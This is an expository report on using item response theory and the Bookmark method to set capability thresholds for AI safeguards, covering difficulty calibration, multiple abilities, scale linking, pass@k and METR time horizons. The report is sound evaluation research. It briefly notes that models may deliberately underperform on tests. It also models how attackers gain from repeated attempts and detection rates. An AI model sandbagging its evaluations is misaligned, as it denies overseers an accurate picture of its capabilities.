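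Checkpoints are also a poor substitute for pupils because many of the 6,612 are the same model at different stages of training and are likely to share its peculiarities.

Truong and colleagues also addressed the shortage of test-takers by recording how likely a model is to succeed instead of whether it succeeded once. In a simulation, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the true difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong answers were needed from at least 64.

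Under the Rasch formula, a single AI model with precisely known success rates would give the difference in difficulty between every pair of tasks. If the model succeeds on one task 80% of the time and on another 40% of the time, the logarithms of its odds of success are 1.39 and −0.41, so the second task is 1.79 logits harder. But the simulated test-takers fit the formula perfectly, whereas a real model from another developer might succeed more often on the second task than on the first.

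### Whether 12 models are enough

Sun and colleagues claimed that 12 models were enough, based on a test in which they re-estimated item difficulties with one model left out at a time. On each of the 21 benchmarks they tested this way, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.972 with the originals, and the lowest single correlation was 0.914. They did not run the test on the four agentic benchmarks.

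These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the two sets of estimates share 11 of their 12 models. Suppose the models had nothing in common, so that knowing which items one found hard told you nothing about the others. The items' average success rates across all 12 models would still correlate with the averages across 11 of them at

√(11/12) ≈ 0.957

provided that each model's results varied equally. Under the Rasch model, when every model makes the same number of attempts, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on its total number of successes, so difficulties should behave in much the same way.

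The benchmarks differ in how far they exceed that baseline. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the average correlation was 0.9985, which would be very unlikely unless the models largely had trouble with the same problems. On a set of 250 logic puzzles about the order of five objects, it was 0.972, not much above what unrelated models would produce.

Another check by Sun and colleagues supports this reading. They ranked the items by overall success rate, then counted how often an individual model did worse on the easier of two items. This happened in 10% of comparisons on AIME24 and 29% on the logic puzzles. Some of these reversals are due to chance, especially on the puzzles, where each model had only four attempts. Even so, a judge who pictured one particular model could reasonably dispute the placement of many pages in a booklet of logic puzzles, and far fewer in the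 mathematics booklet.

### What the ability score stands for

Even a stable scale may not measure what people mean by capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that any benchmark result depends on a theory of capability, which evaluators rarely state. A plain average treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory assumes that a hidden ability produces the answers, and under it two models with the same average can get different ratings.

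For example, a test might have four items with a difficulty of 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. If one AI model solves only the two high-discrimination items and another solves only the two low-discrimination ones, both score 50%. Under the two-parameter model, however, the most likely ability is 0.86 for the first and −0.86 for the second, because success on the high-discrimination items is treated as much better evidence of ability. The Rasch model would give both an ability of 0 because it assumes that all four items are equally good evidence.

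Jo and Wilson have a deeper objection about errors. The theories they discuss come from human testing and treat mistakes as random once ability is taken into account. AI models' mistakes often are not. A model may fail because of how a question is worded, what instructions came before it or which settings the evaluator used, and it may fail for the same reason every time. Jo and Wilson represent this by adding a term for the wording:

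result = σ(θ − b) + s(x) + ε

where s(x) is the effect of the wording x and ε is random error. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so calibration cannot separate a hard task from an awkwardly worded one. Truong and colleagues similarly warn that difficulties estimated under one evaluation set-up may not hold under another. A page in an AI booklet would therefore show how hard a task is with a particular prompt and set of tools. If better tools helped with some tasks much more than others, the order would change.

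This is a good reason to test each task with several wordings and to record the set-up, but not to abandon item response theory. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state and defend the theory of capability they use, but do not claim that any one theory is correct. A Bookmark panel could do part of this in its performance level descriptions, which could also state what help the model has.

### A scale that depends on the models

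Estimates of ability and difficulty also depend on the set of systems and tasks used, and may change when that set does, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo pointed out in 2018. Suppose analysts set the average ability of this year's models to 0, and a panel puts the cut score at 2.0. Next year's models are 1.5 more able on average. If the analysts set the new average to 0, the capability level that was 2.0 becomes 0.5. Keeping the cut at 2.0 would then let through models that the panel had meant to catch.

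Sun and colleagues calibrated each benchmark separately, then rescaled its item difficulties so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. A difficulty of 0.6 in biology is therefore not comparable to 0.6 in mathematics, and an evaluator could not simply merge the two sets of items into one ordered booklet.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, objects that difficulty calibrated on people or current AI systems becomes circular as AI improves, and that item response theory cannot anticipate the difficulty of an item nobody has solved. The second point holds because, if every model fails a task, a higher difficulty estimate always makes those failures more likely, so the data put no upper limit on the estimate.

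Sun and colleagues' method would still give an unsolved task a difficulty estimate, because it assumes, before seeing any results, that difficulties follow a standard normal distribution. If 12 models with an ability of 0 all failed a task, its most probable difficulty would be 1.76 if they made one attempt each, 2.79 if they made four and 4.45 if they made 32. All other unsolved tasks with the same number of attempts would get the same value, even if models were close to solving one and decades away from solving another.

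Hernández-Orallo proposes defining difficulty without reference to the test-takers. In the proposed test, models continue sequences, such as the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A sequence's difficulty is the size, in bits, of the shortest hint found that lets a small reference model continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the reference model then generates. On 51 such items, difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the success of 12 other models. The models' abilities on the test also agreed well with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

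This approach can grade some puzzles before any frontier model solves them. It still depends partly on models, because ability estimates were about 1.46 times as large with a weaker reference model, although the ranking hardly changed. It is also hard to see how to extend the approach to tasks such as breaking into a company's network, where the solution doesn't continue a pattern.

### Linking one year's scale to the next

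Testing companies repeat some items so they can compare scores across changing populations, and the same technique works for AI models. Suppose three repeated tasks had difficulties of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 in the first calibration and −1.3, −0.6 and 0.1 in the second. Each difficulty fell by 1.5, so adding 1.5 to every new ability and difficulty puts them on the old scale, and the panel's cut score can stay at 2.0. This corrects for the arbitrary zero point of each calibration, as long as the repeated tasks keep their relative difficulty.

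The repeated tasks may not stay equally hard. If the solution to the third task has leaked into the new models' training data, its difficulty might be estimated at −1.1 instead of 0.1. The average fall in difficulty would then be 1.9, and every new model would appear 0.4 more capable than it is. With many repeated tasks, analysts could identify and drop a task whose difficulty shifted differently from the others. Keeping the tasks private would make leaks less likely.

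Rapid progress also makes repeated tasks too easy. A model 4 units above a task succeeds on it 98% of the time, so the result adds almost no information about the model's exact ability. Evaluators would have to keep replacing the easiest repeated tasks with harder ones, and small errors in each link would accumulate over the years.

AI evaluators can run an old model unchanged on new tasks if someone has kept a copy, whereas schools cannot retest a pupil from 2020 as they were then. Sun and colleagues used this to add tasks to an existing scale. They kept the 12 models' abilities fixed, ran the models on a new task and estimated only the task's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on overlap, because it links old and new benchmarks through models that have scores on both.

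Neither kind of linking can preserve a scale if the repeated tasks have a different order of difficulty for new models, because no single adjustment would restore the old order.

### What a booklet could already use

For ordinary benchmarks, evaluators could assemble most of the statistical parts of an ordered booklet now. Sun and colleagues have released their item difficulties, and under the Rasch model an item's location at RP67 is its difficulty plus 0.71. No panel could read all 717 biology questions, but Sun and colleagues' procedure for choosing items spread evenly along the scale could cut a long benchmark to 50 pages. Evaluators could also use the models' estimated abilities as impact data, to show the panel which existing models would fall above a proposed cut.

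The same work also measures the gaps in difficulty between adjacent items. In AIME24, the five widest gaps cover half the distance between the easiest and hardest problems. More items do not guarantee smaller gaps. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, yet a single gap covers 17% of its difficulty range. The widest gap in a set of 1,000 logic puzzles covers 3%.

Sun and colleagues filled some of these gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions. They estimated the difficulty of each new version and kept the one closest to the middle of the gap. Human experts checked the selected questions. Across eight benchmarks, adding three new questions to each reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Organisers could do the same after a first round of bookmarks, when they know roughly where the judges want the cut and therefore which gap to fill.

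Agentic tasks are less ready for use in ordered booklets. Two of the sets, one on reproducing published research and one on fixing software, have 45 and 50 tasks, about as many as South Carolina's reading booklet had. But each model attempted each task only once, so the difficulty estimates are uncertain. A booklet from either set would also be least useful to a panel that wanted to set a cut score beyond what current models can do, because tasks that no model has solved can't be meaningfully ordered by difficulty.

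## Whether dangerous tasks fit on one difficulty scale

A bookmark divides all the tasks in a booklet at one point on a scale. This makes sense only if one ability accounts for performance on all the tasks, an assumption called unidimensionality. A test can draw on several skills and still meet this assumption if test-takers who are better at one skill are better at the others to a similar degree. For example, a capability trigger for cyberattacks might cover finding software flaws and moving through a network once inside. The two skills could share a booklet if models that were better at one were similarly better at the other.

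### Two skills in one booklet

Suppose a six-page booklet alternates between tasks that test these skills. Each task depends on only one skill and has a discrimination of 1. Model A has an ability of 1.5 at finding flaws and −1.5 at moving through a network, and model B has the reverse. The last column gives the chances of success for a model with an ability of 0 in both.

| Page | Skill | Difficulty | Location at RP67 | Model A | Model B | Balanced model |
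|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws | −1.0 | −0.29 | 92% | 38% | 73% |
| 2 | Network | −0.6 | 0.11 | 29% | 89% | 65% |
| 3 | Flaws | −0.2 | 0.51 | 85% | 21% | 55% |
| 4 | Network | 0.2 | 0.91 | 15% | 79% | 45% |
| 5 | Flaws | 0.6 | 1.31 | 71% | 11% | 35% |
| 6 | Network | 1.0 | 1.71 | 8% | 62% | 27% |

All three models complete three tasks on average, so a Rasch analysis with these difficulties would give each an ability of 0. If judges put the bookmark after page 3, the cut score is 0.51 and none of the models would trigger safeguards. Yet model A has a 71% chance of completing the task on page 5, which the judges thought was beyond a borderline model.

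A single cut score treats all three models alike, and whether this is a serious mistake depends on the threat. Suppose an attack requires finding the flaw on page 3 and completing the network task on page 4. If the two steps are independent, model A completes both 13% of the time, model B 17%, and the balanced model 25%, so the balanced model is the most dangerous when it works alone. But a human attacker who already knows how to move through networks would get more help from model A, which finds the flaw 85% of the time.

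### How closely AI abilities go together

Results on general benchmarks suggest that AI abilities largely rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component explains 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one explains almost 70% in another collection, although up to three components explained more variance than would be expected from random data.

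A strong general factor still leaves many exceptions. If two skills correlate at 0.8 and both follow normal distributions, about a fifth of the models that are above average in one will be below average in the other.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Predictions based on one general ability ranked a success above a failure 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Many entries were variants of a few base models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Some questions remained related in ways that none of the six structures explained.

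Safety benchmarks fit one scale much less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly, with a misfit index of 0.32 (a value below 0.06 conventionally counts as a close fit). Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

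Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The researchers rejected a single dimension in every version of the analysis, but the number of factors is less certain. Even the three-factor solution did not reach a close fit on the misfit index, and a separate analysis of individual items favoured two or three dimensions depending on the criterion.

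These benchmarks measure refusal and truthfulness, not dangerous capability. A model's willingness to answer harmful questions could be unrelated to its truthfulness even if its hacking and biology skills were perfectly correlated. The study still shows that grouping tests under one label, such as "safety", is no evidence that they share a scale.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found several dimensions in 81 models' responses to a single benchmark, HarmBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. The best one-dimensional statistical model had a prediction error of 0.322 on held-out responses. Separating direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Much of this reduction came from the copyright items, which depend partly on what a model has memorised. Without them,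 a second dimension reduced the error only from 0.293 to 0.278.

A capability test can also measure refusal by accident. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can repair insecure software, counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider blocks it. Blocked attempts can distort the difficulty order of the tasks, and so can deliberate underperformance by models.

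### Cyber, biology, chemistry and AI research

CWE-bench is an unusually direct example of a security test on an IRT scale. In each of its 250 tasks, an AI agent must find and fix weaknesses in real code without being told what they are. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave 11 agents four attempts at each task and fitted the Rasch model to the results. The tasks are defensive, so the scale may not hold for attacks, although both require finding flaws.

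The four best agents succeeded on 64% to 67% of attempts but did not solve the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Different agents also led on different classes of weakness. These differences suggest that the tasks draw on several abilities, though chance would produce some of them. If two agents each have a 20% chance per attempt on a task, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them will solve it within four attempts. Each class also has only 17 to 40 tasks, so with agents this close overall, a change of leader between classes is little evidence of separate abilities. The Rasch analysis assumes a single ability, so it does not settle whether there are several.

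*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate biology and chemistry abilities for 12 models from their answers to 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Relative to the panel of models, eight did better in biology, by up to 2.04 units, and four did better in chemistry. The differences partly followed developers. All three DeepSeek models did better in biology, and three of the four Claude models did better in chemistry. A trigger based on the two subjects combined could hide such differences.

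Most of these questions covered general science, and only 304 concerned specific hazards. Models ranked in much the same order on those 304 as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that models with more general scientific knowledge also tend to have more hazardous knowledge, at least in chemistry, the subject of 265 of the 304 questions. Carrying out laboratory work is very different from answering multiple-choice questions and may depend on other abilities.

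*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) separates scientific knowledge from reasoning in eight kinds of task. In one of them, planning a chemical synthesis backwards from the finished molecule, the models' estimated knowledge was very low but their estimated reasoning ability was much higher. This is a reason to test the two separately, but the analysis had only three models, so it provides little evidence about how often they differ.

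Research on AI agents' software and AI-research tasks usually starts from a single difficulty scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) puts several benchmarks, which include software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, on one two-parameter scale. On tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, the logarithm of the time people needed accounted for 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty. This strong relationship is better evidence that human time predicts difficulty than that the same tasks are hard for all models.

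Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. Their checklist for such scales includes whether one ability per model and one difficulty per task are enough, but they assume so in their own analysis. One of their results suggests that the assumption is imperfect. In 83% of model-task pairs, the repeated attempts all succeeded or all failed, whereas a simpler analysis that treated attempts as independent predicted about 60%. Some of the excess probably arose because that analysis used the time humans take on a task in place of its actual difficulty. The rest could reflect particular models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

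None of these studies compared single-ability and multiple-ability models on tasks that directly measure dangerous capability. For now, a developer that puts such tasks in one booklet is assuming unidimensionality without having shown it.

### Calibration with few models

More data could settle the question, but the most useful test-takers are scarce. A task reveals little about its own difficulty when the models attempting it are much too weak or much too strong. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly

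1 / √(ΣP(1 − P))

where the sum covers every attempt. If 12 models make one attempt each and all have a 50% chance, the standard error is 0.58. If ten of them are three units below the task, they each have only a 5% chance and the standard error rises to about 1.0. A trigger set near the frontier puts evaluators in this position, because only a few models are close to it and those may come from the same developers.

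Evaluators can buy more attempts more easily than they can find more models. The 11,000 attempts that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran cost about $20,000, based on the average costs they report. Each attempt had a one-hour limit, and attempts at tasks that take days would cost far more.

With so few models, estimates of discrimination can be especially unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting their models into halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Only 28% remained on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

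The values fall so sharply because selecting the top 25 items favours those that appear extremely discriminating by chance, having happened to separate a few strong models perfectly from the weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem with statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values unless the data strongly support them. The items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Part of this improvement is automatic, since the priors pull the estimates from both halves towards the same values. The improvement shows that the estimates became more stable, but not that they became correct.

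A task's location in a Bookmark booklet depends on its estimated discrimination, so an unstable estimate makes the location unstable. Take a task with a difficulty of 0 and an estimated discrimination of 2, which puts its RP67 location at 0.35. If the real discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the location should be 0.52. If it is 28%, the location should be 1.26, an error that could move the task many pages.

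Jin and colleagues set all discriminations to 1 because 12 models were too few to estimate 3,773 values separately. That assumption would fit the safety benchmarks poorly, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

Items that every model passes or every model fails cause a different problem, because they can't be used to tell which models are more able. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these items, which is reasonable for comparing current models. Removing the easiest tasks from a booklet would do little harm if the trigger is far above them, but removing the tasks that every model fails could take away the part the judges most need.

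### Tasks no model has solved

Of the 250 tasks in CWE-bench, 20 were not solved by any agent. The Rasch analysis put 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent would probably solve each of them less than half the time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the number ranged from 48 to 78. So the uncertainty extends beyond the unsolved tasks to many that agents solve only occasionally.

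Liu and colleagues excluded cybersecurity tasks that none of their models had solved, because the difficulty of such tasks can't be estimated. Jin and colleagues kept questions that models answered correctly no more often than they would have by guessing. They treated the success rate on these questions as 25.1%, just above the 25% expected from guessing, which gives each question a difficulty of 6.6. A rate of 26% would have given a difficulty of 4.3.

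Failure can also have causes other than difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that an estimated difficulty can also reflect whether a task is feasible and how strictly it is scored. A broken task would therefore look like an extremely hard one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues guard against this by requiring a reference solution that passes the same checks as the agents' solutions. METR has people complete every task at least once, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Both methods show that a task is possible, but they don't establish where it belongs on the models' difficulty scale.

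This matters most if the trigger is supposed to give advance warning. Judges might agree that a borderline model could do every task that current models can do and some that they cannot. The hardest solved task then provides only a lower limit for the cut, and setting the cut there would make it too low, as with any other gap between items. There would be no upper limit until a model solved some of the harder tasks.

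Evaluators could learn something about the difficulty of an unsolved task by dividing it into stages, much as Bookmark booklets give each score point its own page. Some models might complete the first two stages of a network attack even if none completes the third. Evaluators could then locate the first two stages on the difficulty scale, but not the third. The stages are not independent, however, because a model that fails the first may never get to attempt the second.

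### What evaluators could do

The simplest way to handle several abilities is to give each its own booklet. In the six-page example, a booklet of only the flaw-finding tasks would place model A well above a cut of 0.51 and model B well below it. A separate network booklet would reverse their positions. The developer would then have to decide whether safeguards should apply when a model passes either cut or only when it passes both. Requiring both makes sense if the threat is a model acting alone, but if people could supply the missing skill, passing either cut should be enough.

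Dividing the tasks into separate booklets leaves fewer tasks in each, with wider gaps in difficulty between them. An "either" rule also makes measurement error more likely to trigger safeguards unnecessarily. If three booklets each have a 5% chance of wrongly putting a model above the cut, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. That may be acceptable when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

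Subject labels are not always the best way to divide tasks. Stewart and colleagues found that three groups based on the form of the request predicted responses almost as well as seven based largely on the type of harm. In the example, "cybersecurity" would be too broad a label because it covers both skills. A developer should first check whether models of equal overall ability differ consistently on some kinds of task, then split the booklet where they do.

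Multidimensional models estimate several abilities at once and can include tasks that need more than one of them. In a simple two-skill version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the task's discriminations for each, and d sets how easy it is. If both discriminations are 1 and d is 0, a model has a 67% chance whenever its abilities add up to 0.71. Abilities of 0.71 and 0 would do, as would 2.71 and −2. The task's location is now a line of possible combinations instead of a point, so the tasks have no single order to print in a booklet.

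The formula also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in the other, which is unrealistic for an attack in which the model must complete both steps. Extra dimensions also require a lot of data. Stewart and colleagues had only 81 models in their analysis, and adding a second dimension without deciding beforehand which items belonged to it doubled the number of fitted values from 877 to 1,754.

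These models are therefore more useful for checking a booklet than for setting its cut. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a version that places language models and test items on a two-dimensional map. A language model is more likely to succeed on nearby items than its overall ability would suggest. If the tasks around a proposed bookmark formed two distant clusters, with different language models near each, the organisers would have a good reason to split the booklet.

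Expert ratings could supply priors for tasks with few or no successes. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* and *Agent psychometrics* (2026) both cover methods that predict a task's difficulty without running agents on it. *Agent psychometrics* predicts it from the task's features, and the time a human needs could be one such feature. In Liu and colleagues' calibration, each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a 20-hour task would be 2.8 units harder than a two-hour one.

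That calculation extrapolates from tasks that models can solve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, and they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks. For 29% of the METR tasks, an expert supplied the human time because measured times were missing or unsuitable. Expert priors would also weaken one of the Bookmark method's main advantages, an order based on test-takers' performance. If some experts place the unsolved tasks and others put a bookmark among them, the cut score depends on both groups' opinions. Organisers could at least mark the pages for unsolved tasks as provisional and show the judges a range of plausible locations.

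People could also serve as test-takers, since some can solve tasks that no model has solved. But their results would rank tasks by difficulty for people, and that order may differ for AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a challenge solved by 44% of human teams and about 92% of AI agents. In reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), agents did worse than people overall. The results also depend on which people are chosen. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), estimates of the length of task AI could complete changed with the share of top human teams counted as experts.

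Human results are most useful for confirming that a task no model has solved is possible and for suggesting its provisional position in the booklet. Once a few models solve the task, evaluators can replace that position with an estimate from the models' results. If the task moves past the bookmark, the panel should review the cut score.

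## What a success probability means when a model can try many times

Whether a model has "solved" a task depends partly on how often it tried. The Bookmark method's usual criterion of a 67% chance of success doesn't resolve this, because it can mean two things in IRT. The population reading is that 67% of test-takers at a given ability succeed on the item. The repeated-attempt reading is that each test-taker at that ability would succeed on 67% of attempts if they could keep trying without remembering earlier ones.

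Suppose three models with the same estimated ability attempt a task three times each. Here the models differ, but each one is consistent:

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Here every model passes two times out of three:

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Pass |
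| B | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The success rate is 67% in both tables, and two of the three models pass on each attempt. A school test normally records only the first attempt, so its results could not show which case applies. Pupils remember questions, so a true repeat is almost impossible, but an AI evaluator can restart the same model from the same point as often as the budget allows.

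The difference hardly matters for a pupil who sits an examination once, but it matters a great deal for someone who can run a model many times and needs only one success. Model C would be useless to that person in the first case and as good as the others in the second.

Real results fall between the two tables. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

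### At least one success in k attempts

The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would need 299 attempts to reach 95%.

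A Bookmark panel could keep the 67% criterion but apply it to k attempts instead of one. The chance per attempt would then only have to reach

p* = 1 − (1 − RP)^(1/k)

Analysts would then use p* in place of RP in the formula for an item's location. With five attempts, p* is 20%, and an item with a discrimination of 1 is located 1.39 below its difficulty instead of 0.71 above it. With 60 attempts, p* is 1.8% and the location is 3.98 below the difficulty. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 would move twice as far, so allowing more attempts can change the order of items in the booklet.

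In the five-item example, a model at the cut of 1.11 has a 45% chance of answering item 4 correctly and a 27% chance of answering item 5 correctly. With five independent attempts at each, it would have a 95% chance of getting item 4 right at least once and a 79% chance of getting item 5 right at least once.

Low probabilities are hard to measure. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will all fail. An evaluator who saw ten failures might reasonably report that the model could not do the task, yet someone who made 60 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

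When there are some successes, putting the observed success rate into the formula tends to underestimate pass@k. Truong and colleagues use an estimator that avoids this bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(H − c, k)/C(H, k)

H is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of sets of k runs that contain no success. With one success in ten runs, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 50%, while the simple formula gives 41%. The estimator works only when k is no larger than H, so ten runs cannot directly give pass@60.

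IRT can help by using results from other tasks and models. Truong and colleagues ran 12 language models up to 2,500 times on each of 120 questions, then tried to recover the pass@k curves from 50 runs per question. Predictions based on the Rasch model were closer to the full results than those from the simple formula for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. But they had first removed questions with extremely low success rates, because those questions did little to distinguish the models. This makes sense for comparing models, but in a test of dangerous capability, the removed questions could be the ones on which many attempts make the most difference.

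### Why attempts are not always independent

The pass@k formula needs the success rate of a particular model on a particular task. An IRT model predicts that rate from one ability and one difficulty, and the prediction can be wrong in a way that repeats on every run. For example, if GPT-5 had an average success rate of 50% on the tasks it solved on some runs but not others, its average over all the tasks was also 50%. Applying the formula to that average predicts at least one success in six runs on 98% of tasks, but GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds.

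The third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed may still include some it could do. If it had a 5% success rate on a task, it would fail six times in a row 74% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian found that runs of the same model on the same task agreed much more often than independent runs should. They account for this by treating the success rate itself as uncertain. For each pair of model and task, they draw a rate from a beta distribution centred on the IRT prediction. A correlation parameter, ρ, controls how far the rates spread out. Every pair has exactly the predicted rate when ρ = 0, and as ρ approaches 1, each pair either always succeeds or always fails.

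The effect on pass@k can be large. With a predicted rate of 5%, pass@60 is 95% at ρ = 0 and, for two illustrative values, about 61% at ρ = 0.1 and about 21% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it is 5%, because 5% of models can do the task and extra attempts do not help the others.

The same problem affects averages over a whole benchmark. If a model has a 10% chance on each of ten tasks, it will probably solve all ten within 60 attempts at each. A model that always solves one task and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but it will have solved only one after 60 attempts at each. An evaluator should therefore calculate pass@k for each task before averaging.

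Some of the agreement between runs comes from the set-up, such as the instructions and settings that Jo and Wilson warn about. If the evaluator leaves these unchanged, any failure they cause will probably recur. But an attacker could reword the request, supply different tools or learn from earlier failures, so simple reruns may underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### How many attempts a threat allows

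The right number of attempts, k, depends on the threat. If an attacker can look for a flaw in their own copy of a program, a failed attempt uses only computing time and nobody else notices it. A successful attempt is also easy to recognise if the program crashes or reveals a password. In this case k could be in the hundreds, limited by the attacker's budget.

An attacker who cannot check the results gains much less from repeated attempts. Suppose a model produces 60 plans for making a toxic chemical and 5% of them would work. If the attacker cannot tell which ones, and has the materials to try only one, the chance of success is still 5%. Testing several plans would improve the odds, but each test could take weeks and put the attacker at risk.

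Detection can also end the attempts early. Suppose defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d, and the attacker has to stop once they do. The attacker succeeds immediately with probability p, or fails unnoticed and starts again with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of success on every possible attempt gives

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds 84% of the time if defenders notice 1% of failures (d = 1%), but only 21% of the time if they notice 20%. The result depends heavily on d, which a test on an undefended simulated network can't measure.

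Other threats require the model to succeed at every step. If it must complete k independent steps and gets one try at each, its chance is p^k. A 67% chance per step gives a 2% chance of completing ten steps. If the model can check each step and try it up to five times, its chance of completing all ten rises to 96%. So evaluators need to know which parts of an attack the model can repeat, as well as how many times it can start over.

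Harmless uses of AI can also require high reliability. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is a close relative of an item's location. It expresses a model's ability as a length of time, the time that skilled people need for tasks the model completes with a chosen probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the formula

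P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped curve, t is the time people take, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the two-parameter IRT model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from human times instead of the models' results, and each model has its own slope, whereas in ordinary IRT each item does.

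An item's location is a level of ability, while a time horizon is the task length at which a particular model's chance of success falls to 50% or 80%. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

With natural logarithms, setting P to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β). In METR's original study, the factor was between 4 and 6. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5's horizons, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 5.5 implies a slope β of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5's 67% horizon would be a little under an hour, and its 20% horizon about 12.5 hours.

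Five independent attempts turn a 20% chance of success into 67%, so GPT-5's "67% horizon" could be one hour with one attempt or half a day with five. The half-day figure is too high because GPT-5's attempts were far from independent. The calculation also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR warns that its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one, because two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Better performance on very long tasks can even lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

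METR's reasons for preferring 50% to a figure near certainty are mostly practical, like the statistical case for RP50 in education. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Using 50% rather than 80% also made little difference to the trend in the original study, where the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

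Progress has since accelerated. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. If the 50% horizon were still 4 to 6 times the 80% horizon, the latter would be about 5 to 7 hours.

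The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to test the model well.

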